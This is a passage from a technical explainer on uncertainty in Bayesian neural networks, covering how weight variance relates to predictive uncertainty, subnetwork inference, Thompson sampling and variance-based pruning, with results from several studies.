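Schodt and colleagues also change what the weight variances mean. In ordinary Bayesian training, the noise in the data has its own variance, separate from that of the weights. They remove this term and train the network so that the variance of its output matches the whole scatter of the data. The weight distributions must then be wide enough to reproduce the noise as well. In the three-feature model, this method would give w₁ a variance of about 1, the variance of the noise, instead of 1/99, and more examples would not reduce it. A large weight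 variance is therefore a sign of ignorance only if the training objective accounts for noise somewhere else. Schodt and colleagues recommend the method for small networks, which then need no second output to predict the noise.

### Wider weights and narrower predictions

Because sensitivity and variance are multiplied together, a network's predictions can become more certain while its weights become less so. Choi, Park and colleagues observed this in networks that predict molecular properties (*Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, 2026). Each network takes a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as links. Five layers with ordinary fixed weights turn the graph into 64 numbers, called features. A Bayesian output layer, trained with Bayes by Backprop, then multiplies each feature by an uncertain weight and adds up the results.

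The study used six datasets, ranging from about 2,900 to 2 million molecules and covering properties such as boiling point and enthalpy of formation. It trained 30 networks from separate starting points for each setting. Its main example is the partition coefficient, which describes how a compound divides between octanol and water. As the share of training data used rose from 1% to 20%, the mean standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, while prediction error and predictive uncertainty both fell. The other five datasets showed the same pattern.

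In a linear output layer, the output's sensitivity to a weight is the feature that the weight multiplies, so the predictive variance is the sum of zᵢ²σᵢ², where zᵢ is a feature and σᵢ² is the variance of its weight. Choi and colleagues propose latent-posterior alignment as the explanation, meaning that training makes features larger where the weight variance is smaller.

Predictive variance can fall even when every weight becomes less certain. Suppose two features both equal 1 and their weights have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2. The predictive variance is 0.0425. If both standard deviations double, to 0.1 and 0.4, but the features change to 1.9 and 0.1, the predictive variance falls to 0.0377, because the prediction now depends almost entirely on the more certain weight.

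To measure alignment, Choi and colleagues define a score:

1 − (sum of |zᵢ|σᵢ) / (sum of |zᵢ| × sum of σᵢ)

The score rises from 0.5 to 0.77 in the two-feature case, and it rose with the amount of training data in all six datasets. With 64 features of equal size the score is already 0.984, so even a strong shift in alignment looks small on this scale. The score also does not depend on the overall size of the features, so halving every feature would leave it unchanged but cut the predictive variance to a quarter. Size clearly matters in these networks, since the 5% of test molecules with the most uncertain predictions had larger features than the rest but much the same alignment.

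Choi and colleagues then tried to disrupt the alignment. In separate experiments they added a penalty on the sum of the features' absolute values, a penalty on the features' Euclidean length, and a term that rewarded large features where the weights were uncertain. All three lowered the alignment score and raised both the predictive uncertainty and the error. However, the penalties also changed the size of the features, how many were in use and how well the network could fit the data. The researchers therefore conclude that alignment contributes to predictive uncertainty, but they do not claim that it is the only cause.

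Two further tests changed the weight variances more directly. Reducing the influence of the KL term in the training objective narrowed the posteriors, especially with more data, but hardly affected the predictive uncertainty or the error. A narrower prior also narrowed the posteriors, but it raised both the predictive uncertainty and the error. In these networks, then, the average width of the weight distributions was a poor guide to predictive uncertainty, which sometimes rose as the distributions narrowed.

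A final experiment added a reward for alignment to the training objective. Predictive uncertainty fell, while accuracy and the weight variances stayed about the same. The network had received no new information about molecules, so the drop in uncertainty could have been unjustified. The match between predicted intervals and actual outcomes did not get noticeably worse on the main dataset, but it got slightly worse on some of the others. Predictive uncertainty became more closely related to the number of training molecules with similar features.

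These results are consistent with the rule that more data narrows the posterior. In a linear model with fixed features and known noise, an extra example can never increase the exact variance of a weight. Here the earlier layers learn new features at each data size, so the output weights multiply different quantities. The distributions are also mean-field approximations, and their standard deviations moved closer to the prior's value of 1 as the data grew. Choi and colleagues studied only networks with fixed earlier layers and a mean-field output layer. It is not known whether the same alignment appears when all the weights are uncertain, or with correlated posteriors, Laplace approximations or ensembles.

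### When uncertainty can change a decision

An uncertain output matters to a decision only if another plausible value would lead to a different choice. Suppose that a system chooses one option when the output is positive and another when it is negative. The margin is the distance between the mean output and zero. If the output is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation s, then

flip probability = Φ(−margin / s)

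Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. With weights A, B and C, s is 0.36. With a margin of 0.3, the flip probability is about 20%, so about one in five networks drawn from the posterior would choose the other option. With a margin of 2, the probability is about 1 in 70 million. The predictive variance is 0.13 in both cases, but the decision is uncertain only when the margin is 0.3.

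The same test works for a single weight. A weight has decision relevance at an input if varying it within its posterior could flip the choice. A Gaussian has no outer edge, so the test needs a cut-off, such as two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Within that range, A can move the output by up to 0.02, B by up to 0.6 and C by up to 0.4. At a margin of 0.3, either B or C alone could flip the decision, but at 0.5 only B could. At a margin of 2, even all three together could not flip it, because they would move the output by at most 1.02.

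Weight A has the largest variance, but it matters only if the margin is below 0.02. If the weights are correlated, the right variance for changing one weight while holding the others fixed is its conditional variance rather than its marginal variance.

A classifier with several classes usually chooses the class with the highest score. The margin is then the difference between the top two scores, and the relevant sensitivity is how much that difference changes when a weight changes. A weight that raises both scores equally does not affect the choice between those two classes, however uncertain it is.

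### Using uncertain weights to explore

A system that learns from its own choices can make use of possible flips. If it always takes the action that currently looks best, it may never find out that another one is better. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, deals with this by acting on a random draw from the posterior:

1. Draw one complete set of weights.
2. Use these weights to predict the reward of each action.
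3. Take the action with the highest predicted reward.
4. Observe the actual reward, update the posterior and repeat.

Suppose the output in the earlier example were the difference in predicted reward between two actions. This procedure would choose the apparently worse action about 20% of the time when the difference was 0.3, and practically never when it was 2. It therefore experiments mainly when the posterior gives more than one action a substantial chance of being the best.

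*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* tested the method on a task in which an agent repeatedly receives a mushroom's features and decides whether to eat it. Eating an edible mushroom gives a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one gives −35 half the time and 5 otherwise, an average of −15. Leaving the mushroom gives 0. Eating therefore has a positive average reward only if the mushroom is more than 75% likely to be edible, but an agent that never eats one cannot learn which are edible.

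The agent's network had two hidden layers of 100 units and predicted the reward from the mushroom's features and the proposed action. For each choice, the agent drew two sets of weights and averaged their predictions. Averaging two draws halves the variance, which reduces exploration. In the example with a margin of 0.3, the flip probability would fall from 20% to 12%. After each step, the agent trained the network on random batches from its last 4,096 experiences.

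The three comparison agents used ordinary networks. One always took the action with the highest predicted reward. The other two did the same, except that one took a random action 1% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The paper measured each agent's cumulative regret, which is how far its total reward fell short of what an agent with perfect knowledge would earn, and averaged it over five runs. The agent with no random actions ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps, then suddenly began to eat and did much better. The Bayesian agent tried both actions from the start and soon made almost no mistakes.

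The agent with 5% random actions continued to lose reward because of them after it had learned the task. Half of its random actions are wrong, or 2.5% of all its choices. Under the task's rewards, this reduces its reward by an average of 0.375 for each poisonous mushroom and 0.125 for each edible one. Thompson sampling, by contrast, becomes less random as the posterior narrows.

The experiment is good evidence that a distribution over weights can guide exploration, but it covered only one small task and did not compare the Bayesian agent with one that used an ensemble or another source of uncertainty. It also did not test individual weights.

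### Detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use "regret" for the part of a prediction's expected error that the best possible predictor would avoid. For a Bayesian prediction scored by squared error, the expected regret equals the variance of the mean output across the posterior. In the example with weights A, B and C, the expected regret is therefore 0.13 if the posterior is correct.

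Researchers more often test uncertainty in other ways, such as selective prediction, where a system withholds its most uncertain predictions and the test is whether it makes fewer errors on the rest. But errors also come from noise. Paplhám and colleagues give the example of an image that people label "cat" and "dog" equally often. A classifier that gives each label a probability of 50% has zero regret but will still be wrong half the time. If another image is certainly a cat and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 55%, all of the expected loss is regret.

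Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, tests whether unfamiliar inputs receive higher uncertainty than familiar ones. The best score for this task is how likely an input is under the distribution of unfamiliar data divided by how likely it is under the distribution of familiar data. This ratio does not depend on the network's weights. An unfamiliar input can have low predictive variance if the output at that input is not very sensitive to the uncertain weights.

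In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, *probly* found that a single ordinary network with fixed weights was highly competitive at catching errors through selective prediction, although some ensembles and related methods did better. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed the single network for images very unlike the training data, such as close-ups of textures.

Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. About 50 people had labelled each test image, so they could estimate how much of the loss came from disagreement about the correct label. The table shows four of the methods, averaged over three runs. The ranking score measures how well each method's epistemic uncertainty orders its predictions by expected log loss, a penalty for giving a low probability to the correct label. A score of 0 means a perfect order and 1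 means a random one. Each novelty score is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. The "similar" images come from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes, and the "very different" ones include handwritten digits and textures.

| Method | Accuracy | Ranking score (lower is better) | Novelty score, similar images | Novelty score, very different images |
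|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 95.9% | 0.495 | 0.902 | 0.929 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.8% | 0.506 | 0.872 | 0.907 |
| SWAG | 90.0% | 0.288 | 0.822 | 0.836 |
| Mean-field inference | 89.1% | 0.380 | 0.831 | 0.816 |

The ensemble was the best of the four methods at detecting unfamiliar images, although it assigns no variance to any weight. SWAG and mean-field inference ranked their own predictions better, but they also made many more errors. On the 10,000 test images, the mean-field network made about 1,090 mistakes and the ensemble about 410. Even with a perfect ranking, a user of the mean-field network would have to reject almost 11% of the images to remove every mistake.

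Accuracy does not explain all of SWAG's advantage. Paplhám and colleagues also measured the average regret remaining as each method withheld more of its most uncertain predictions. This measure penalises both a poor predictor and a poor ranking, and SWAG still had the lowest value of the 14 methods, at 0.112 compared with 0.136 for the ensemble.

The same experiments tested whether epistemic uncertainty ranks losses better than aleatoric uncertainty, the estimated noise. The aleatoric estimate ranked them better for 12 of the 14 methods, including all four in the table. The differences were often small. For mean-field inference, the ranking score was 0.364 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.380 with the epistemic one. The two estimates ranked the test images in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.96), so separating them added little.

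A method that did well at one task often did poorly at another. The rank correlation between methods' results for regret and for novelty detection was only 0.18 for similar images and 0.04 for very different ones. Regret was also a poor guide to which images to label next. On image datasets with one label per training image, choosing the images with the highest true regret typically gave results 4% worse than choosing at random. A high error on one image does not mean that its label will improve predictions for many others.

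Toure and Stephens provide evidence from other kinds of data. They compared ordinary mean-field inference, their low-rank version, SWAG and an ensemble of five networks. Each method learned from one population and then had to recognise inputs from another. The scores have the same meaning as the novelty scores above:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Low-rank | Mean-field | SWAG | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
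| Adult intensive-care patients | Newborns | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.634 | 0.738 |
| Air quality in Beijing | Air quality in Guangzhou | 0.710 | 0.492 | 0.585 | 0.730 |
| Film reviews | News articles | 0.640 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.657 |

Both versions of Bayes by Backprop beat the ensemble on the hospital data, though scores varied considerably between runs. The ensemble was best on the other two datasets. On the air-quality data, the mean-field version did no better than chance. The low-rank version, whose weights are correlated, beat the mean-field version in all three tests. This fits the role of the pair terms in the variance formula, but the low-rank networks also had far fewer trainable parameters, so the correlations may not be the only reason.

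Toure and Stephens report a novelty score of 0.500 for ordinary networks. They measured disagreement between predictions from different weight settings, which is always zero when the weights are fixed, so the score does not test plain confidence. A fair test would have used the network's own predicted probabilities, as is possible with any classifier.

The weight-based methods were more useful for deciding which air-quality forecasts to trust. Withholding the most uncertain 20% of forecasts reduced the low-rank network's average error by 17.4%, the largest improvement of any method in that comparison. Its prediction intervals contained the true value 79% of the time, compared with 31% for the ensemble. SWAG's intervals contained it 97% of the time but were much wider.

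## Which weights carry a network's predictive uncertainty

Among weights A, B and C, the one with the largest variance contributed less than a thousandth of the predictive variance. Researchers can test whether the same happens in a trained network by fixing most of its weights at their means, letting only a few vary, and measuring how much predictive uncertainty remains. If high-variance weights carry the uncertainty, most of it should remain when only those weights vary.

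### Subnetwork inference

Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, developed this idea to save memory. A full covariance matrix for the 11.2 million weights of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, would take up about 500 terabytes. Their method keeps the mean of every weight but gives a variance to only a small subset:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
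2. Choose a subset of the weights.
3. Fit a Laplace approximation to the subset, including all covariances within it, while every other weight stays at its trained value.
4. Predict with the whole network, treating the output as linear in the chosen weights.

Pruning sets weights to zero. Subnetwork inference sets variances to zero instead, so the network keeps nearly all its accuracy.

The ideal subset of weights would reproduce the predictions of the full posterior. Comparing predictions over all possible inputs is difficult, so Daxberger and colleagues compared the subset's approximate posterior over the weights with the full posterior. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, because the KL divergence is not well defined when some weights have a single fixed value.

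For a single weight, the calculation is short. Fixing the weight at its mean moves every possible value to the mean, and the average squared distance moved is the weight's variance. A weight that keeps its distribution adds nothing. If the weights are independent, the squared distance for the whole network is

W² = Σ σᵢ²(1 − mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if weight i may vary and 0 if it is fixed. The distance is therefore smallest when the subset consists of the weights with the highest variances.

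This formula has no term for sensitivity. When only one of A, B and C can be kept, it selects A, because fixing B and C discards a total variance of only 0.26. The output then keeps 0.08% of its predictive variance, whereas keeping B would have preserved 69%.

Exact marginal variances are impractical to compute for a large network, so Daxberger and colleagues estimated them with a diagonal Laplace approximation or SWAG. They argued that ignoring correlations between weights does less harm when choosing weights than when computing the final uncertainty. An experiment on a regression network with 2,600 weights supported this. The training inputs formed two separate clusters, and a good method should be uncertain between them. A full covariance over a subset of the weights preserved more of that uncertainty than independent variances over all the weights. When the subsets were small, choosing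 them by exact marginal variance also preserved more uncertainty than choosing them at random.

### Results on rotated digits and corrupted photographs

The researchers kept variances for 42,438 of ResNet-18's weights (0.38%), chosen by SWAG variance. That was the largest subset whose covariance matrix they could handle, at about 7.2 gigabytes. They trained the network on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested it on rotated digits. They also trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity.

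The table gives the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. Values closer to zero are better.

| Test images | Highest SWAG variance | Random subset | Ensemble of five | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, not rotated | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| MNIST, rotated 60° | −2.10 | −3.85 | −3.60 | −4.29 |
| MNIST, rotated 180° | −3.32 | −6.63 | −7.16 | −7.43 |
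| CIFAR-10, uncorrupted | −0.27 | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, most severe corruption | −1.47 | −2.82 | −1.88 | −3.03 |

The chosen subset did much better than a random one of the same size in every row except the first. Error rates were almost the same for both subsets and for the fixed network, so the gain came from lower confidence in wrong answers. On the unrotated digits, however, the network was almost always right, and the chosen subset made it less confident than it should have been.

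The ensemble was still better on uncorrupted photographs, and it was clearly the best at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, where most of the other methods, including subnetwork inference, performed about equally. On severely corrupted images, however, the ensemble did not catch up with subnetwork inference when more networks were added. The subset's covariance matrix needs as much memory as about 163 copies of the network, but ensembles improved little beyond about 15 members.

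These results show that a very small share of the weights can supply useful predictive uncertainty, and that the choice of weights matters. They support using high SWAG variance to choose those weights, but not high posterior variance in general.

### The weights of dead units

Daxberger and colleagues first tried to choose the ResNet-18 subset using diagonal Laplace variances. The output had zero sensitivity to the selected weights on every training example, because they belonged to dead units, which are neurons whose input is negative for all the training data. The network's neurons use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input, so small changes to a dead unit's weights don't affect the output.

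The data add no precision to a dead unit's weights, so their Laplace variance equals the prior variance. If every weight has the same prior, this is the largest variance a diagonal Laplace approximation can give. The rule therefore ranks dead weights first, although they barely affect the network's function. They are in the same position as w₃ in the three-feature model.

SWAG assigns these dead weights almost no variance, whereas the other method assigns them the largest possible variance. SWAG measures how far a weight moves during training, and a weight with zero gradient does not move. The rule therefore leaves these weights out when it uses SWAG variances.

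A high variance might still be useful if unfamiliar inputs switched the dead units on, as happens when a new input turns on the third feature. Faller and Martin (2025), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, provide evidence against this for ordinary image corruptions. They tested subsets of 200 weights on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When they used diagonal Laplace variances to choose the subset, the results were indistinguishable from those of a network with fixed weights. On all their regression datasets, subsets chosen this way gave a predictive variance of exactly zero at every size tested. In one of those networks, 93% of the parameters had almost no gradient.

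Subsets chosen by SWAG variance did slightly better in the same tests. For images with impulse noise, the average negative log-likelihood was 1.861 with fixed weights and 1.831 with the SWAG subset (lower is better). Choosing the weights with the largest absolute values gave 1.836, so SWAG variance had little advantage over a rule that used no variances.

### Combinations of weights

Faller and Martin's own method chooses directions, which are combinations of many weights moving together, rather than individual weights. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 independent weights with equal variances. Any single weight accounts for 1% of the predictive variance, but the direction in which all 100 move equally accounts for all of it.

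The method starts with a rough covariance matrix, either diagonal or Kronecker-factored, and uses it to estimate how the outputs vary together on a sample of training inputs. To find useful directions, it identifies the main patterns of variation and traces each one back to the combination of weights that produces it. Faller and Martin prove that with the exact covariance matrix and the actual test inputs, this construction gives the best possible match to the full predictive covariance for a given number of directions. They could compute this ideal version in their smaller networks, where it gave a close match with fewer directions than 1% of the number of weights.

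The practical version also generally beat the subsets of single weights. With 200 directions from a Kronecker-factored matrix, the score on images with impulse noise improved to 1.660. The exception was the regression network with 93% inactive parameters, where some subsets did slightly better, perhaps because the few active weights already formed a natural subset.

### Sensitivity as the guide

*Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (Raha, Khare and Patra, 2026) analyses mathematically which subset of weights best preserves the predictive variance of a full Laplace approximation. It proves that every subset underestimates this variance on average, and that adding weights to a subset never makes the underestimate worse.

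Fixing a weight removes its own variance and also reduces the variance of the weights correlated with it. Take the earlier pair of weights, each with variance 1 and with correlation 0.9, and an output equal to their sum. The output's true variance is 3.8. Fixing one weight leaves the other with only its conditional variance of 0.19, so the output keeps 5% of its variance. Faller and Martin prove a similar upper limit for directions.

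To compare subsets of the same size, Raha and colleagues derive a formula for the average predictive variance:

(s²/N) · trace[(Λ + s²V/N)⁻¹ Λ]

N is the number of training examples, s² is the noise variance and V contains the prior precisions. Each entry of Λ is the average product of two weights' sensitivities, so the diagonal entries are the mean squared sensitivities. For a subset of weights, the formula uses only their rows and columns.

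If the off-diagonal entries of Λ are zero and both the noise variance and the prior precision are 1, a weight with mean squared sensitivity a contributes a/(Na + 1). The three-feature model fits this case exactly:

| Weight | Posterior variance | Mean squared sensitivity | Contribution to average predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| w₂ | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.0067 |
| w₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

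The ranking by contribution is the exact reverse of the ranking by variance. A weight with more data about it has a lower variance, but it also affects more of the inputs over which the formula averages, and the second effect is always slightly larger. The contribution levels off at 1/N, or 0.01 here. It therefore matters little which well-determined weights the subset contains, but filling it with weights that the data hardly constrain is a serious mistake.

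The main theorem extends this result to some networks with correlated weights. As the training set grows, the probability approaches one that the subset with the largest mean squared sensitivities is the best of its size and that the subset with the highest diagonal Laplace variances is the worst. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The average product of two different weights' sensitivities is the same for every pair of weights.
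- All weights have the same prior variance.
- The sensitivities rarely take extreme values, and the weights inside the subset are clearly separated from those outside it in mean squared sensitivity.
- The subset is small relative to the data, so that k³ log(p)/N approaches zero, where k is the size of the subset and p the number of weights.
- New inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs.

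The condition on pairs is the hardest to accept, since some weights in a real network interact far more than others. Raha and colleagues defend it by pointing to symmetries that other researchers have found in trained networks and in theoretical models of very wide networks. They also prove a weaker result that lets sensitivities interact unequally, as long as the interactions are small. If the mean squared sensitivities differ enough, the high-sensitivity subset still does at least as well as the high-variance one, though another subset may do better.

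In regression with equal priors, the sensitivity rule selects the weights with the largest diagonal precision, and therefore the smallest conditional variances. Its ranking of the weights is the exact reverse of the diagonal Laplace rule's.

Raha and colleagues also propose a greedy version that accounts for correlations. It shortlists twice as many weights as needed by squared sensitivity, selects the one with the largest precision, and recalculates the precisions of the others with the selected weight free to vary. Although the paper says the aim is to keep the weights with the "greatest variability", the algorithm keeps those with the largest precisions, and so the smallest conditional variances. In the earlier example with two features that were always on together, each weight starts with a precision of 99. Once the algorithm selects one, the precision of the other falls to about 2, so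 the algorithm would select an unrelated weight with a precision of 3 next.

### Tests on songs, images and a bandit

Raha and colleagues tested the rules on YearPredictionMSD, where a network estimates a song's release year from 90 audio features. The network had 98,801 weights and was trained on 463,715 songs. For subsets of 50 to 10,000 weights, they measured the average gap between the subset's predictive standard deviation and that of the full Laplace approximation. The gap shrank sharply as the subset grew under both the sensitivity and greedy rules. It shrank much less when they chose the weights with the highest diagonal variances or those closest to the output.

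The order was the same for ResNet-110, an image classifier with 1,730,129 weights, trained to separate CIFAR-10 images into two arbitrary groups of five classes each. On smaller versions of this network, the gap was roughly ten times smaller with the new rules than with the two older ones. The greedy rule had no advantage in the smallest network but a clear one in ResNet-110, which suggests that correlations between weights mattered more in ResNet-110.

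These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that k³ log(p)/N is close to zero. For the song data, it is already about 3 with the smallest subset of 50 weights. The agreement is therefore evidence that the rule works more widely than the proof guarantees. But the reference for the ResNet-110 comparison is limited, because the curvature was based on 2,000 training images instead of all 50,000 to make the full calculation possible. A close match also shows only that a subset gives nearly the same result as the full Laplace approximation, which may itself be wrong.

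A separate experiment tested decision-making on the wheel bandit, in which an agent sees a random point in a disk and chooses among five actions. Each action normally gives a reward of about 1, but in an outer ring covering 9.75% of the disk, one action gives about 50, and the quadrant determines which. The agent used Thompson sampling with a network of 11,001 weights for 16,000 rounds. An agent that never found the large rewards would collect about 76,000 less in total than with perfect play. The table shows the average shortfall from perfect play over 25 runs, with standard errors.

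| Weights with a variance | 100 weights | 500 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Highest diagonal variance | 47,185 ± 7,275 | 33,796 ± 7,465 |
| Closest to the output | 35,340 ± 7,577 | 30,556 ± 7,943 |
| Largest squared sensitivity | 38,177 ± 6,905 | 8,212 ± 355 |
| Greedy rule | 21,569 ± 5,895 | 8,617 ± 575 |

An agent with no weight variances lost 43,299 ± 7,147. With 500 weights, agents using either new rule lost about a quarter as much as those using the high-variance rule, and their small standard errors indicate that they found the large payments reliably. With 100 weights, the sensitivity rule was not clearly better than no variances. Results were similar when the ring covered 19% of the disk. The experiment also tests the rules outside the theorem's setting of familiar inputs, because exploration depends on uncertainty about actions the agent has rarely tried.

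### Why high variance worked in one paper and failed in the other

Daxberger and colleagues found that high-variance weights were a good choice, while Raha and colleagues proved that they can be the worst one. The results differ mainly because they concern different kinds of variance. Raha's theorem is about diagonal Laplace variances, which Daxberger's group also found unusable for ResNet-18. Their successful subset used SWAG variances. A weight needs a gradient to move during training, so a high SWAG variance already implies some sensitivity.

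The test inputs also differed: the theorem averages over inputs like those in training, whereas the largest gains in the earlier paper came on rotated and corrupted images. Such a shift can reverse the ranking of weights by their contribution to predictive variance. In the small model, if the third feature were on in 10% of new inputs, w₃ would supply about 87% of the average predictive variance instead of none. But shift cannot be the whole explanation, because the SWAG subset also beat a random one on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images.

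The two papers also set the prior differently. To make up for the missing weights, Daxberger and colleagues multiplied the prior precision by the fraction of weights in the subset. For ResNet-18, this makes the prior variance of each remaining weight about 263 times larger. The proof that subsets always underestimate the predictive variance assumes an unchanged prior, so it does not cover this rescaling. If only w₂ could vary in the three-feature model and its prior precision fell to 1/3, its variance would be 0.43, more than the correct 0.33. Faller and Martin did not rescale the prior in this way, which may help explain why they saw only small improvements with SWAG subsets while Daxberger's group saw large ones. The much smaller subsets in the later study could also explain the difference.

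Finally, the papers measured success differently. Log-likelihood improves with any increase in uncertainty that corrects overconfidence, even if the result is further from the full Laplace approximation. A subset could therefore do well in one paper's tests and badly in the other's.

### Combining variance and sensitivity

As mentioned earlier, *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* ranks weights by their average contribution to the variance of the output. For independent weights, this score combines variance and sensitivity:

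Sᵢ² = σᵢ² × mean of gᵢ² over the training data

Dead weights therefore score zero.

The method fits a mean-field posterior to all the weights and computes their scores. It then selects the highest-scoring weights that together account for about 90% of the total score, fixes the rest at their means, and samples the selected weights with HMC. This corrects the variances of the selected weights and recovers the correlations among them, which the mean-field posterior leaves out.

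The share of weights needed to carry the uncertainty varied widely, so there is no standard fraction. A small network that learned a wave-shaped function needed 79 of its 141 weights (56%). A network for Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, needed 28,214 of 172,401 (16%), and one that predicted pressure on a cone in hypersonic flow needed 840 of 16,321 (5%).

Sampling all the weights was feasible for the 141-weight network and provided a reference. The mean-field posterior was too uncertain near the training points and too confident in the gaps between them. The hybrid method came closer to the reference in both places. Full sampling took too much computation for Burgers' equation, so there was no reference for that problem. The average prediction error there rose from 3.8% with the mean-field network to 7.52% with the hybrid, even though the hybrid preserved most of the estimated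 variance.

The score uses mean-field variances, which can be several times too small when weights are correlated, and it leaves out the terms for pairs of weights. It also averages over training inputs, so a weight that matters only for unfamiliar inputs gets a low score.

### Networks with only some random weights

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, question the assumption behind all these methods that the full posterior is the ideal and a subset is a substitute that takes less computation. They prove that a network can approximate any continuous distribution of n-dimensional outputs with just n random biases (numbers that neurons add to their weighted inputs), provided that the network is wide enough and the random biases come before the last layer. The fixed weights turn the noise from these biases into the required distribution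 for each input.

The spread of the random biases need not come from the data. Two networks could make identical predictions with their randomness in different places, so the location of the variance does not by itself show which parts of a network the data leave uncertain. The theorem shows what such networks can represent, but it does not guarantee that training will find a good solution.

In experiments, Sharma and colleagues found no consistent benefit from making every weight random. With a Laplace approximation on CIFAR-10, a network with random weights only in its input and output layers slightly outperformed one with all its weights random, although it had 900 times fewer random weights. On both ordinary and corrupted images, it also outperformed a network whose random weights were chosen for having the highest SWAG variances, even though that network had more random weights and a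 full covariance matrix.

Mean-field inference gave a similar result in a larger network. The table shows accuracy and average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on CIFAR-10.

| Random weights | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 |
| All | 94.69% | 0.214 |
| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 |
| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 |
| Output layer and last block of layers | 95.59% | 0.168 |

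Making all the weights random was worse than making none random. The cause may be a poor approximation rather than the true posterior, which nobody can compute for a network of this size. Sharma and colleagues re-examined draws from the large HMC experiment of 2021 and found that its three runs agreed on the class of 90% of ordinary test images, but of fewer than 60% under some corruptions, so even that experiment had probably not explored the full posterior.

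The best layers to make random also depended on the method. They were the input and output layers for the Laplace approximation, the input layer and first block for SWAG, and, as measured by the likelihood score, the last block and output layer for mean-field inference.

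## Variance as a guide to which weights can be removed

Unlike subnetwork inference, pruning removes a weight's mean as well as its variance. Pruning a weight does more harm the further its mean is from zero and the smaller its variance, so a pruning rule needs both.

### The cost of deleting one weight

Near the trained weights, the Laplace approximation treats the negative log posterior as a quadratic function with curvature matrix H. Deleting weight i moves it from its mean μ to zero. If every other weight stays fixed, the negative log posterior rises by

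½ Hᵢᵢ μ² = ½ (μ/σ)²

The two sides are equal because σ² is the weight's conditional variance, 1/Hᵢᵢ. The ratio |μ|/σ is the weight's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), so deleting the weight raises the loss by half the squared SNR, which is 0.5 for an SNR of 1 and 50 for an SNR of 10.

In the three-feature model, with outputs averaging 3 for the first two features, deleting w₁, the low-variance weight, raises the loss by about 437. Deleting w₂ raises it by about 6, and deleting w₃ doesn't change it. But if w₁ had the same variance and a mean close to zero, deleting it would barely raise the loss, so variance alone does not measure how much a network depends on a weight.

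In 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed pruning by this cost, which they called saliency. They did not describe it in terms of a posterior. Their curvature came from the training error alone, with no prior, and they relied on three approximations:

- Training has reached a minimum, so the slope of the error is zero.
- The error is nearly quadratic around that minimum.
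- The cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs.

The last approximation ignores all off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Computing the diagonal entries takes about as much work as computing a gradient. The procedure deletes some of the weights with the lowest saliency, retrains the network and repeats.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the training error much less than deleting those with the smallest magnitude. Random deletion raised it so much that its curve did not fit on the same graph. The predicted increase in error agreed well with the actual increase for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters. Beyond that point, interactions between parameters and departures from the quadratic shape became too large for the prediction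 to stay accurate. With retraining, the error on both training and test data stayed almost the same until about 60% of the parameters had been deleted.

Based on charts of the saliencies, Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from a larger network of 10,000 parameters. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. The saliency formula predicts changes in the loss, which do not always match changes in accuracy.

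### Letting the other weights adjust

Often the remaining weights can take over part of a deleted weight's work. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, presented a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon that calculates the best adjustment. It looks for the change d in all the weights that minimises ½ dᵀHd, on the condition that weight i ends at zero. The solution is

d = −(μ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × column i of H⁻¹

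and the cost is

μ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

The weight's diagonal entry in H⁻¹ is its marginal variance. Removing the weight and adjusting the others therefore raises the loss by ½(μ/σ)², as before, but σ² is now the marginal variance instead of the conditional one. The marginal variance is never smaller than the conditional variance, so adjusting the other weights can reduce this increase but never enlarge it.

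The difference can be very large. In the earlier example, where two features are on together in all 98 examples, each weight has a posterior mean of 1.49 if the outputs average 3.

| When one weight is deleted | Variance to use | SNR | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other stays fixed | Conditional, 0.01 | 14.8 | 110 |
| The other adjusts | Marginal, 0.50 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

In the second case, the remaining weight grows from 1.49 to 2.97 and compensates for the removed one. Nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the prior, which penalises one large weight more than two smaller ones.

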